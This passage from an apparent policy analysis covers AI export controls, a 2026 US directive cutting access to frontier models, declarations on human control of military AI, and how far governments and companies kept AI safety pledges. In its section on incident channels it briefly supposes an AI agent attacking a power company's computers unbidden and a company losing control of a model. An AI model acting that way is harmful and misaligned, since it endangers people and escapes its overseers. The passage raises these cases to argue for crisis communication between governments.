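The charge of inconsistency is much stronger where a control stops the kind of cooperation that governments have promised. At Seoul, American leaders welcomed plans to link allied safety institutes. Anthropic had worked with one of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the June directive barred the institute's foreign staff, along with everyone else outside the United States, from using the model. Chatham House argues that restricting these institutes does nothing to prepare the United States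 for a crisis caused by AI, and weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in one.

The directive also fits badly with the first Pax Silica declaration, whose signatories intend to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, including frontier models. American officials had offered partners a relationship they could rely on, then removed access without warning them. The officials could reply that a promise to "endeavor" allows for emergencies, and that they lifted the directive within three weeks.

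### Sharing safety knowledge while withholding hardware

The argument that export controls and cooperation are compatible relies on Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972. Throughout these years, the United States and its allies ran a joint committee, CoCom, to keep advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc. The two sides only had to agree that an accidental war would be worse than giving up a few options, and they could do that without trusting each other or trading freely.

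Rivals could treat AI in the same way. A government can report a serious accident, explain how it tests models for hacking ability or warn about a terrorist group without selling chips. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the United States tightened its export controls, which is modest evidence for this view.

A test in July 2026 shows how much governments can learn about each other's AI models without an agreement. The Chinese company Moonshot released a large model called Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a week later the British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. In a simulated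 attack on a company's network, it succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The institutes worked without Beijing, so this was not cooperation between rivals, but China's government could run similar tests on any American model it can use.

The comparison with arms control has two weak points. Promises about AI are harder to check, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show which model a data centre is training. Sharing safety knowledge can also spread dangerous knowledge, since a detailed test of whether a model can hack into a power station may help someone train a model to do it. Governments can share incident reports and general testing methods fairly safely, but probably not everything that would make the tests useful.

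### Controls as leverage

Some supporters of controls see them as bargaining tools. The best evidence for this view is the truce over rare earths. Washington and Beijing each imposed a new measure in autumn 2025, suspended it at about the same time and extended the suspension to the same day in January 2027. China extended its suspension while negotiating a wider trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Xinhua reports that the suspension for the 16 American entities implemented the results of trade talks. Each government evidently valued relief from the other's restrictions.

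This shows that a state can use export controls to get relief from another state's controls, but not that it can use them to secure an agreement on AI safety. Neither government has published a deal that exchanges chip licences for limits on dangerous models. The truce is also fragile, and Global Rift warns that a two-month extension does not amount to a settlement.

The main chip rules are also hard to use as leverage, because China would have to believe that the restrictions will end if it agrees. It has little reason to believe this when a committee chairman says the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The United States should not trade the chips for a promise if they really are a military danger, and being willing to trade them makes China's claim that security was an excuse more convincing. Washington weakened its position when it approved H200 sales,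 giving up part of what it had to offer without announcing any commitment on AI safety in return.

### Do controls push China towards self-reliance?

Critics of export controls argue that they push the target country to depend less on the country imposing them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. One of their measures was forking, in which a programmer copies a project to build on it. Around major American policy events, forks of Chinese projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 a week per project, or about one extra fork every seven weeks. For American projects the increase was 0.012 a week, or about one extra fork every year and a half.

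The gap was widest for export controls that directly restricted computing power. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need fewer chips, such as compressing models. Chinese models then spread well beyond China. American and Chinese scientists mention them in papers at similar rates, although they hardly appear in American patents.

These findings fit the self-reliance argument, but they show an association rather than a cause. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first chip rules, so programmers everywhere had another reason to start working on language models. China's government had also already named technological self-reliance as a national priority in its plan for 2016 to 2020. Comparing China with the United States deals with some of these problems, but the two countries differed in many ways besides export controls.

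Chinese developers also relied on American hardware. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800, a chip the 2022 rules did not cover. A defender of controls could argue that China would be further ahead if it had been able to buy everything it wanted, and Kimi K3's results show that a gap remained in July 2026. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* describes a growing recognition that the chip controls have "underdelivered". They have probably slowed China, but it still produces models good enough for other countries to choose over American ones, and each new American restriction makes that choice easier.

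### What June 2026 did to allies' confidence

The directive affected US allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the directive ended that access within days. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technological sovereignty, called the episode "another wake-up call". Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands were also alarmed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, said Europe could not build on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

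Some of the sharpest criticism came from Americans. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the government's AI export programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) compares the affair to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time, and recalls that European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed.

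Washington probably did not mean to cut its allies off, although the phrase "kill switch" suggests that it did. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that Americans lost the models too, and argues that officials probably used export control because it was the only legal tool immediately available for a safety problem. This reading is reasonable but not very comforting for an ally, because a government that loses its cyber defence tools is just as exposed whether or not the loss was intended.

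Europe's desire for independence also predated the directive. The EU had announced a plan for technological sovereignty shortly before it, and Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, many of which must have started earlier. The cutoff strengthened the existing argument for independence by giving it a clear example.

Allies' next actions were less dramatic than their statements. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica at the end of June, two weeks after the cutoff and while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that European and American security specialists continued to trust each other after years of joint work. Allies seem to have concluded that access to American AI was unreliable, but that they would be worse off without it. Europe's hesitation over the San Francisco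 Declaration in November is consistent with that conclusion.

Other governments have few good alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so only a handful of states can afford to train them. They recommend that the rest negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open-weight models in reserve and share resources with their neighbours. Lutnick had offered something like a guarantee at the G7 summit in June, when he proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to frontier models. CEPA objects that Washington could withdraw this access at any time, and that governments would compete to stay on the list.

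Lifting the directive did not return the decision to the companies. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people told CNBC in July that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models, but a White House official denied that it approves releases. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the government had still not published its framework for such models. It was unclear whether the framework allowed American developers to share these models with foreign governments.

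## What have the major powers declared about military AI and human control?

Armed forces also want the chips and models that the United States and China restrict. Some military AI guides weapons, such as drones that find their own targets, but much of it helps people at desks sort intelligence, choose targets or predict when an engine will fail. The AI summits did not cover military AI, so governments have dealt with it elsewhere. Since 2023 they have written several texts that most states can endorse, and the American and Chinese leaders have made separate statements after meeting. Both kinds of text rely heavily on the idea that humans should stay in control.

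### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023 and did not invite Russia. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed its Call to Action. They agreed that armed forces should use AI in line with international law, that the people using it should understand it well enough, and that humans remain responsible for decisions made with its help. They also invited states to write national strategies for military AI.

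The signatories did not rule out any weapon or name any decision that a machine should never make. They warned that adopting AI before testing it properly may cause accidental harm, but also that adopting it too slowly may put an army at a disadvantage. A military could therefore cite the text to justify either slowing down or speeding up. China's representative told the summit that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the UN.

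The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. Again, about 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. The Blueprint is more practical than the Call to Action. Governments agreed on the need for legal reviews, risk assessments, testing, and measures to build confidence between rival armies. They also wanted to keep AI from helping terrorists and others acquire weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to maintain "appropriate human involvement" but did not define "appropriate".

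Support fell sharply at the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information, where national security allows, about how each country oversees its military AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

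### The American declaration

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the Hague summit and published a revised version that November. The revised version had 47 endorsing states by the end of 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024, not including China or Russia.

States that endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy accept ten measures, which are more detailed than anything in the REAIM Call to Action. Senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, including weapons. Armed forces should define each system's purpose clearly, test it for that purpose throughout its life, and train operators not to trust its output too readily. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Officials from the endorsing states met in Maryland in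 March 2024 and formed working groups to discuss how to carry out the measures.

The declaration has no inspections or reporting duties, and it does not require a person to approve each attack. The February draft also had a clause calling on states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped the clause from the November version.

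| Date | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| November 2023 | US Political Declaration | 47 in 2023; 58 by the end of 2024 | Yes (author) | No |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | About 60 | Yes | No |
| February 2026 | REAIM principles, A Coruña | 35 | No | No |

China endorsed only the vaguest of the four texts. That fits the theory that rivals can agree on a statement if it is general enough, but China may also have not endorsed the other three because it preferred to discuss the issue at the UN, as it had said in The Hague.

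The American refusal in A Coruña is easier to explain, because the government had changed. The Trump administration had already refused to endorse the Paris statement. Two weeks after A Coruña, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which committed it to less and did not concern its armed forces. Some delegates in Spain also said that tension between the United States and Europe had made governments reluctant to sign. The lower number of endorsements is therefore only weak evidence that states have lost interest in limits on military AI.

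### Lima: one sentence about nuclear weapons

The most specific promise that Washington and Beijing have both published came from President Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two leaders also stressed that the risks of military AI needed careful thought. China's account of the meeting recorded the same agreement.

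The United States gave up nothing, because its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human "in the loop" for such decisions. Britain and France had made similar commitments, but this was a new public position for China. Six months earlier, an American arms control official had urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment, and neither had done so.

The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which a leader bases that decision. An AI system could scan satellite data for missile launches, indicate that an attack was under way and recommend a response. If a president then had a few minutes to decide, a human would be in control in the sense meant at Lima, but might have little information beyond the system's output. The clause that the United States dropped from its own declaration in 2023 would have covered this case, because it also applied to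 "informing" the decision.

Officials did little to build on the sentence over the next year and a half. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in May that China had raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but that the leaders had not discussed it in depth and no further talks had followed. It advised Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and let experts discuss the details.

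### September 2026: a dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. They were the first under Trump, but Biden's officials had held AI talks with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, although *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue.

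According to the Chinese account summarised in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump during the visit that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Late on 25 September, the last day of the visit, the White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

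China published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they are nearly identical, except that the American one has "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but China kept writing "AI". This difference is harmless, but it shows that each government feels free to describe a joint result in its own way.

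The channel is the more useful of the two results, at least in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on it in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Such incidents might include an American company losing control of a model, or an AI agent carrying out a cyberattack that neither government had ordered.

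Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and channel among the leaders' eight results, and separately reports that the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also treats the two as separate agreements. An accident involving a military AI system could fall under either, so officials will need to decide in advance who calls whom.

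### Shenzhen: three accounts of one conversation

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, four days after ten Pax Silica members had signed the San Francisco Declaration. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls.

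Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. At the APEC leaders' meeting the same day, he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned such regulation could hamper innovation. These positions are compatible if the guardrails are an understanding between the two governments alone.

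In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi says that China and the United States should step up contacts, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi had used almost the same words in the 2023 Initiative. This was Xi's proposal, and Xinhua does not say that Trump accepted it. By contrast, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Chinese officials choose such verbs carefully, so the difference is probably deliberate.

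Bessent gave the third account the day after the meeting, when he told the business channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this very important. No written statement released after the talks seems to include this agreement.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone's choice of which truck to hit, but the second would not if a person had ordered the operation. An army could meet the second version without changing its practices, because it is hard to imagine a major operation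 that no commander ordered.

Bessent may have been loosely summarising a real exchange. Xi's general phrase about human control also covers military AI, so a listener could easily have taken Trump's assent to it as an agreement about war. China may also have preferred not to put a military promise in writing. But the White House does not seem to have published one either, so Chinese reluctance is not the only possible reason for the omission. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

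### What "human control" can mean

Almost any government can endorse human control, because no commander wants a weapon they can't control. But people use the phrase "human control" for very different arrangements.

| Meaning | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | Says yes before the system fires | An officer confirms each target that software suggests |
| Supervising | Watches, and can stop the system | A ship's air defences fire at incoming missiles unless the crew intervenes |
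| Setting rules in advance | Chooses the area, the time and the kind of target | A drone patrols an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects |
| Ordering the operation | Decides to attack, and answers for the result | A general sends a swarm of drones that divide up the targets themselves |

The drone in the third row already exists as the Harpy, which Israel developed in the late twentieth century. Once launched, it can attack a radar without further human approval. Its makers could still say that a human controls it, since a human decides where and when to send it.

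How much control a person gains from approving each strike depends on how much time they have. If software suggests 300 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has 12 seconds for each, hardly enough to read a name and look at a picture. A commander who approves no individual strikes may have more control if they spend a day deciding that a drone may attack only radars, in an empty stretch of desert, for two hours.

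Supervision can fail in the same way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. Its operators could have held their fire, but they had very little time to question the classification, and their missile killed both airmen.

The two governments' policies show how loosely the phrase can be interpreted. A Pentagon directive requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every strike. In 2018 China told UN talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once activated and are indiscriminate in their effects. Hardly any army would want such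 a weapon, and China could develop many others without breaking its proposed ban.

Outsiders also can't easily check which kind of control an army uses. A software setting can determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval or attacks on its own, and the wreckage of its target will look the same either way. To find out, an inspector would need to see the weapon's code and battle records. Armies guard both closely, because an enemy who understood how a weapon chooses its targets could learn to fool it.

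### Are such statements any use?

Sceptics have a strong case. As far as anyone has shown, none of these texts has stopped either government from building a weapon, and the nuclear promise matched what Washington already did. The military race has continued. In the same interview in which he announced the agreement on military AI, Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said competition would not affect the agreement. That may be true of the version about launching major operations, because neither side would gain much by breaking it. It is much less likely for a promise to keep humans involved in the use of every drone. Such a promise would matter when an enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator, but keeping it then would put a side at a disadvantage against one whose drones can carry on alone.

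A shared phrase can even do harm if each side understands it differently. Suppose American officials believe China has promised that a human will approve every strike, while Chinese officials think they have promised only that a commander will order each operation. If a Chinese drone then sank a boat without a human approving the strike, American officials might think China had broken its promise, while Chinese officials might see an ordinary use of a weapon. The two governments would then be arguing about good faith as well as the sinking during a crisis.

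But the phrase also gives officials a starting point for talks. Biden's and Xi's diplomats agreed in Lima on a sentence about nuclear weapons, and both governments published it, so their successors don't have to argue again about whether the principle is acceptable. They can discuss what it means for early-warning systems, or whether it should cover AI that recommends targets to a nuclear commander. CNAS had this in mind when it proposed talks between experts. This would be a modest use of the Lima sentence, but so far officials have mostly missed the opportunity.

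Critics can also quote a published statement. If a leak showed that a nuclear power had let software launch missiles without a human decision, other governments could cite the Lima statement, and the offender would find it harder to call the practice normal. The promise reported from Shenzhen would be much less useful to critics, because China could deny making it and no known Chinese text proves otherwise. In either case, critics would first have to discover the breach.

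The best argument for the recent talks is that they may help in a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers without anyone having told it to attack, Chinese officials might well suspect the US military. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and send technical records to support their account. Beijing might not believe them at first, but if neither side wanted a war, both would gain from clearing up the mistake.

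A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Regular meetings would let officials learn whom to trust and agree on what counts as an incident. That makes the dialogue more valuable than its vague agenda suggests, if the two governments keep holding it when relations are bad.

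Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If they want to turn Bessent's remarks into a written promise, their officials will first have to choose between the phrases "any military decisions" and "major military operation".

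## How have analysts interpreted these declarations, and does the record bear them out?

Analysts disagree about the civilian declarations much as they do about the military ones, but they have more evidence to argue about. Since the Bletchley summit, governments have opened institutes to test AI models, companies have published safety policies, and researchers at the University of Toronto have graded the G7's promises on AI.

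### Theatre, contest, confusion or first steps

Csernatoni (2024), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls much of this diplomacy "summit pageantry" in *The AI Governance Arms Race*. Leaders meet, draw attention to AI and make voluntary promises, and the display makes it easier to overlook the lack of enforceable rules. She still considers Bletchley an essential step. She wants summits to launch binding treaties on the riskiest and fastest-moving technologies, and other bodies to focus on what they do best, such as human rights for the Council of Europe and unequal access for the UN. Four months before the Paris summit, she worried that it would push safety aside in favour of economic growth, and it largely did.

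CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes something closer to a contest over who writes the rules. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the report had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft. Most governments have the same aims for AI, from preventing harm to helping their own industry, but they rank these aims differently and do not all want common rules. The United States now accepts cooperation only on its own priorities. China wants a system under the UN but does not expressly call for the same policies everywhere. Britain, Canada, Japan and other middle powers want common rules most, because foreign companies lead AI development and these countries do not want to become subordinate to the United States or China.

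If CERRE is right, middle powers should sign most texts, while great powers should sign only those they wrote or those that don't constrain them. The American record since 2025 fits this well: the United States refused to sign in Paris, signed the undemanding New Delhi text and issued several declarations of its own. But the theory is compatible with almost any behavior, since even the support the United States and China gave each other's UN resolutions in 2024 could be read as either cooperation or a contest for votes.

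Another explanation, in Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026), is that governments mean different things by "AI". Some people use the term for chatbots, some for machines that outthink humans, and others for quite ordinary software. They disagree even more about the speed and scale of AI's effects. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial but modest" effect on the economy over decades, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI to transform nearly every part of society very soon. A minister who agrees with Amodei might accept costly limits that one who agrees with Acemoglu would have little reason to accept.

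Beliefs do seem to matter. American interests in AI hardly changed when Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, but American diplomacy did. However, a lack of shared knowledge does not seem to have been the main obstacle to stronger declarations, because better evidence did not produce them. Scientists published two full editions of the International AI Safety Report between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, and in that time the word "risk" disappeared from the declarations.

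Defenders of the summits see them as first steps. Ritchie and colleagues write that nobody disputed that Bletchley had begun "an iterative process of consensus-building". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a process might lead to an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments would first test frontier models, then link their testing institutes, agree on safeguards at the AI summits, monitor whether countries keep to them and finally try inspecting data centres. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join.

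Belfield expected this to take years or decades, as it did with nuclear energy. By December 2026 governments had done the testing and some of the linking, but they had not agreed on any safeguards at the summits. Belfield had also counted on an American order requiring developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it.

Chatham House doubts that governments will get much further before a crisis makes inaction worse for them than coordination. The United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. If that is right, the early steps are still useful if they give governments people and tests they could use in a crisis.

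### Floridi's argument about inflation

The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a more detailed case against declarations in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, comparing them to money. Printing more money without producing more goods reduces what each note can buy, and he argues that issuing more declarations without more enforcement similarly reduces each one's influence on behaviour. The first declaration on a subject can be valuable because it gives governments a shared vocabulary and may feed into later laws, and a second may reinforce it. By the tenth or twentieth, a new declaration mainly shows that governments have not moved beyond issuing them.

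Floridi thinks the warnings about AI are true, unlike those of the boy who cried wolf, but that people stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on them. People also tire of hearing that every summit is historic, and their distrust spreads to other institutions. Companies and states still face the same incentives as before, so they change little except how they talk.

This inflation is partly accidental, because every organisation wants to look relevant, and partly deliberate, because powerful states and companies benefit from a clutter of weak texts. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is which, since the same weak text could result from an honest failure to agree on anything stronger or from a successful effort to prevent it.

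Floridi's most serious charge is that empty declarations do harm. He argues that the public sees the activity and assumes somebody is in charge, campaigners use up their time on drafting, and ministers answer demands for a law by pointing to the talks. His examples include Robodebt, an automated scheme in Australia that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court struck down in 2020. He says both countries had adopted AI ethics principles. But both schemes began years before the OECD principles of 2019, so false reassurance from those principles cannot explain why governments introduced the schemes.

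Floridi also cites a contested finding by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway that countries which ratified human rights treaties sometimes had worse human rights records afterwards. This is an awkward example for an advocate of binding rules, because treaties are binding. Floridi attributes the finding to a lack of enforcement at home, which suggests that enforcement matters more than whether a text is legally binding.

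Floridi does not reject all soft law, and has helped to write some. He distinguishes iterative soft law, which leads step by step to binding rules, from substitutive soft law, which takes their place. Decades of non-binding texts on data protection, for example, led to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. He offers four indicators for telling the two apart while officials are still drafting:

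- a sunset clause or a procedure for reviewing the text;
- a statement that the text prepares for a binding one, with a timetable;
- specific duties for identifiable actors;
- some monitoring or reporting, however slight.

A text with none of these is "almost certainly substitutive". One with all four can still lead nowhere if governments lose interest.

By this test, Floridi classes the UNESCO Recommendation and the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts as substitutive. He finds that UNESCO and New Delhi fail on all four counts. He gives the Seoul summit some credit for the companies' commitments, but points out that the ministers assigned no regulatory duties. The Paris summit included more countries but added no enforcement. He thinks only the OECD principles are arguably iterative, because OECD members review one another's progress and the principles featured in the legislative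 history of the EU's AI Act.

Two of these verdicts are doubtful. The UNESCO Recommendation has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation, so it should not fail on all four counts. Floridi also calls his indicators necessary, yet he considers the OECD principles a success even though they came with no timetable for a binding text. He attributes their success to the institutions around them, which his indicators do not measure.

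The summits also fit the story of the boy who cried wolf less well than he suggests. He writes that Bletchley, Seoul and Paris each pledged historic cooperation on AI safety, but the Paris declaration contained few new plans for safety, and the New Delhi declaration did not use the word. Governments gave one strong warning at Bletchley and then gradually turned to other subjects. That may be an equally serious failure, but it differs from the story, in which people stop listening because the warning is repeated.

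### Is Floridi fair to Bletchley?

Floridi writes that the Bletchley Declaration created no institution, no way of checking compliance and no timetable for following up. The table applies his indicators to the text.

| Indicator | What the Bletchley signatories agreed | Does the text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Review | To meet again in 2024, with nothing about revising the text | Barely |
| Timetable for a binding text | To develop policies that may differ from country to country, with no treaty and no date | No |
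| Named duties | Developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the text names no company or ministry | In part |
| Monitoring | To encourage developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities; no government has to report anything | No |

The declaration does badly, though slightly better than he allows. Governments set a date for another meeting and kept it. Much of what the Bletchley summit produced, including the expert panel and Britain's new testing institute, was not part of the declaration.

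The companies' pledge at Seoul does much better on the same test. It names the firms responsible, sets a deadline, and requires them to publish something outsiders can check. It lacks only a timetable for a binding text.

Floridi considers the surrounding institutions when he judges the OECD principles, so it is fair to judge Bletchley the same way. On that basis, the process looked iterative until about mid-2024. Governments could then have moved from asking companies for policies to agreeing on common safeguards, but the next two hosts preferred other subjects. His verdict is therefore more convincing for the summit series as a whole than for its first declaration.

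### The institutes and the science report

Defenders of the summits can point to the testing institutes as a practical result. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had an AI safety institute or a similar body less than a year after Bletchley: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The first three institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, are technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers.

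Some of the seven would have existed without the declaration. The British institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, more than six months before the summit. The EU's AI Office regulates under the AI Act, and the EU had been designing such an institution since 2021. Singapore adapted a research centre it had funded in 2022. The other four, in the United States, Japan, Canada and France, might not have existed without Bletchley.

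Even four may be too many, since the United States announced its institute the same month as the summit and must have planned it earlier. But a summit gives ministers a deadline, because they want something to announce when they arrive. Araujo and colleagues think the British process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced both the American and the Japanese institutes. They also note that governments used the first two summits to make announcements about such bodies.

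The network of institutes is more clearly connected to a declaration. At Seoul, leaders welcomed plans to link the institutes, and by September 2024, according to Belfield, an international network had eleven members. These were the ten countries and the EU that had endorsed the Seoul Declaration. China, which was not a member, had its own AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it.

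The institutes have also lasted. Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, yet in July 2026 their institutes were still working together to test a Chinese model. But Chatham House calculates that the £100 million Britain committed to its institute is less than major AI companies spend in a week.

An interim version of the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists more than 1,100 references, many of them on company safety policies. This is good evidence that governments can keep a joint scientific project going. Decisions that governments made because of the report are harder to find.

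### How far companies kept their word

At Seoul, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, define how much risk would be intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest part, a promise "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own limit.

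Sixteen companies made these commitments at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. METR lists the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025, just after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a policy for severe risks. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on devices. The other six had published no comparable document. They included all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the leading developer in France, which had hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

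Twelve of the twenty companies, or 60%, have published policies, but that figure overstates the pledge's effect because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Of the 17 companies that still had to write one, nine did, or 53%. The civil society tracker that found only six of the original sixteen firms fully compliant was stricter because it also gave partial marks.

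The twelve policies scored low in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded them on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible for doing so. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power, from which they took their standards. But they found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had followed through.

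Even so, Stelling and colleagues report that new legislation increasingly incorporates these voluntary policies into disclosure requirements for companies. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, requires developers to disclose safety information. Bengio had welcomed the pledges in 2024 but said that governments would need to back them up with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

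### From principles to binding texts

The OECD principles have the best claim to have influenced a law. The EU's AI Act applies only to products that meet its definition of an "AI system", and lawmakers took most of that definition from the one the OECD had revised in November 2023. The negotiators of the Council of Europe's convention used the OECD definition too. Companies that sell in several countries benefit if governments use the same definition.

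The EU would very probably have passed an AI law without the OECD principles. Its own expert group, of which Floridi was a member, published similar principles shortly before the OECD did. The OECD principles probably influenced the wording of the AI Act more than the decision to pass it.

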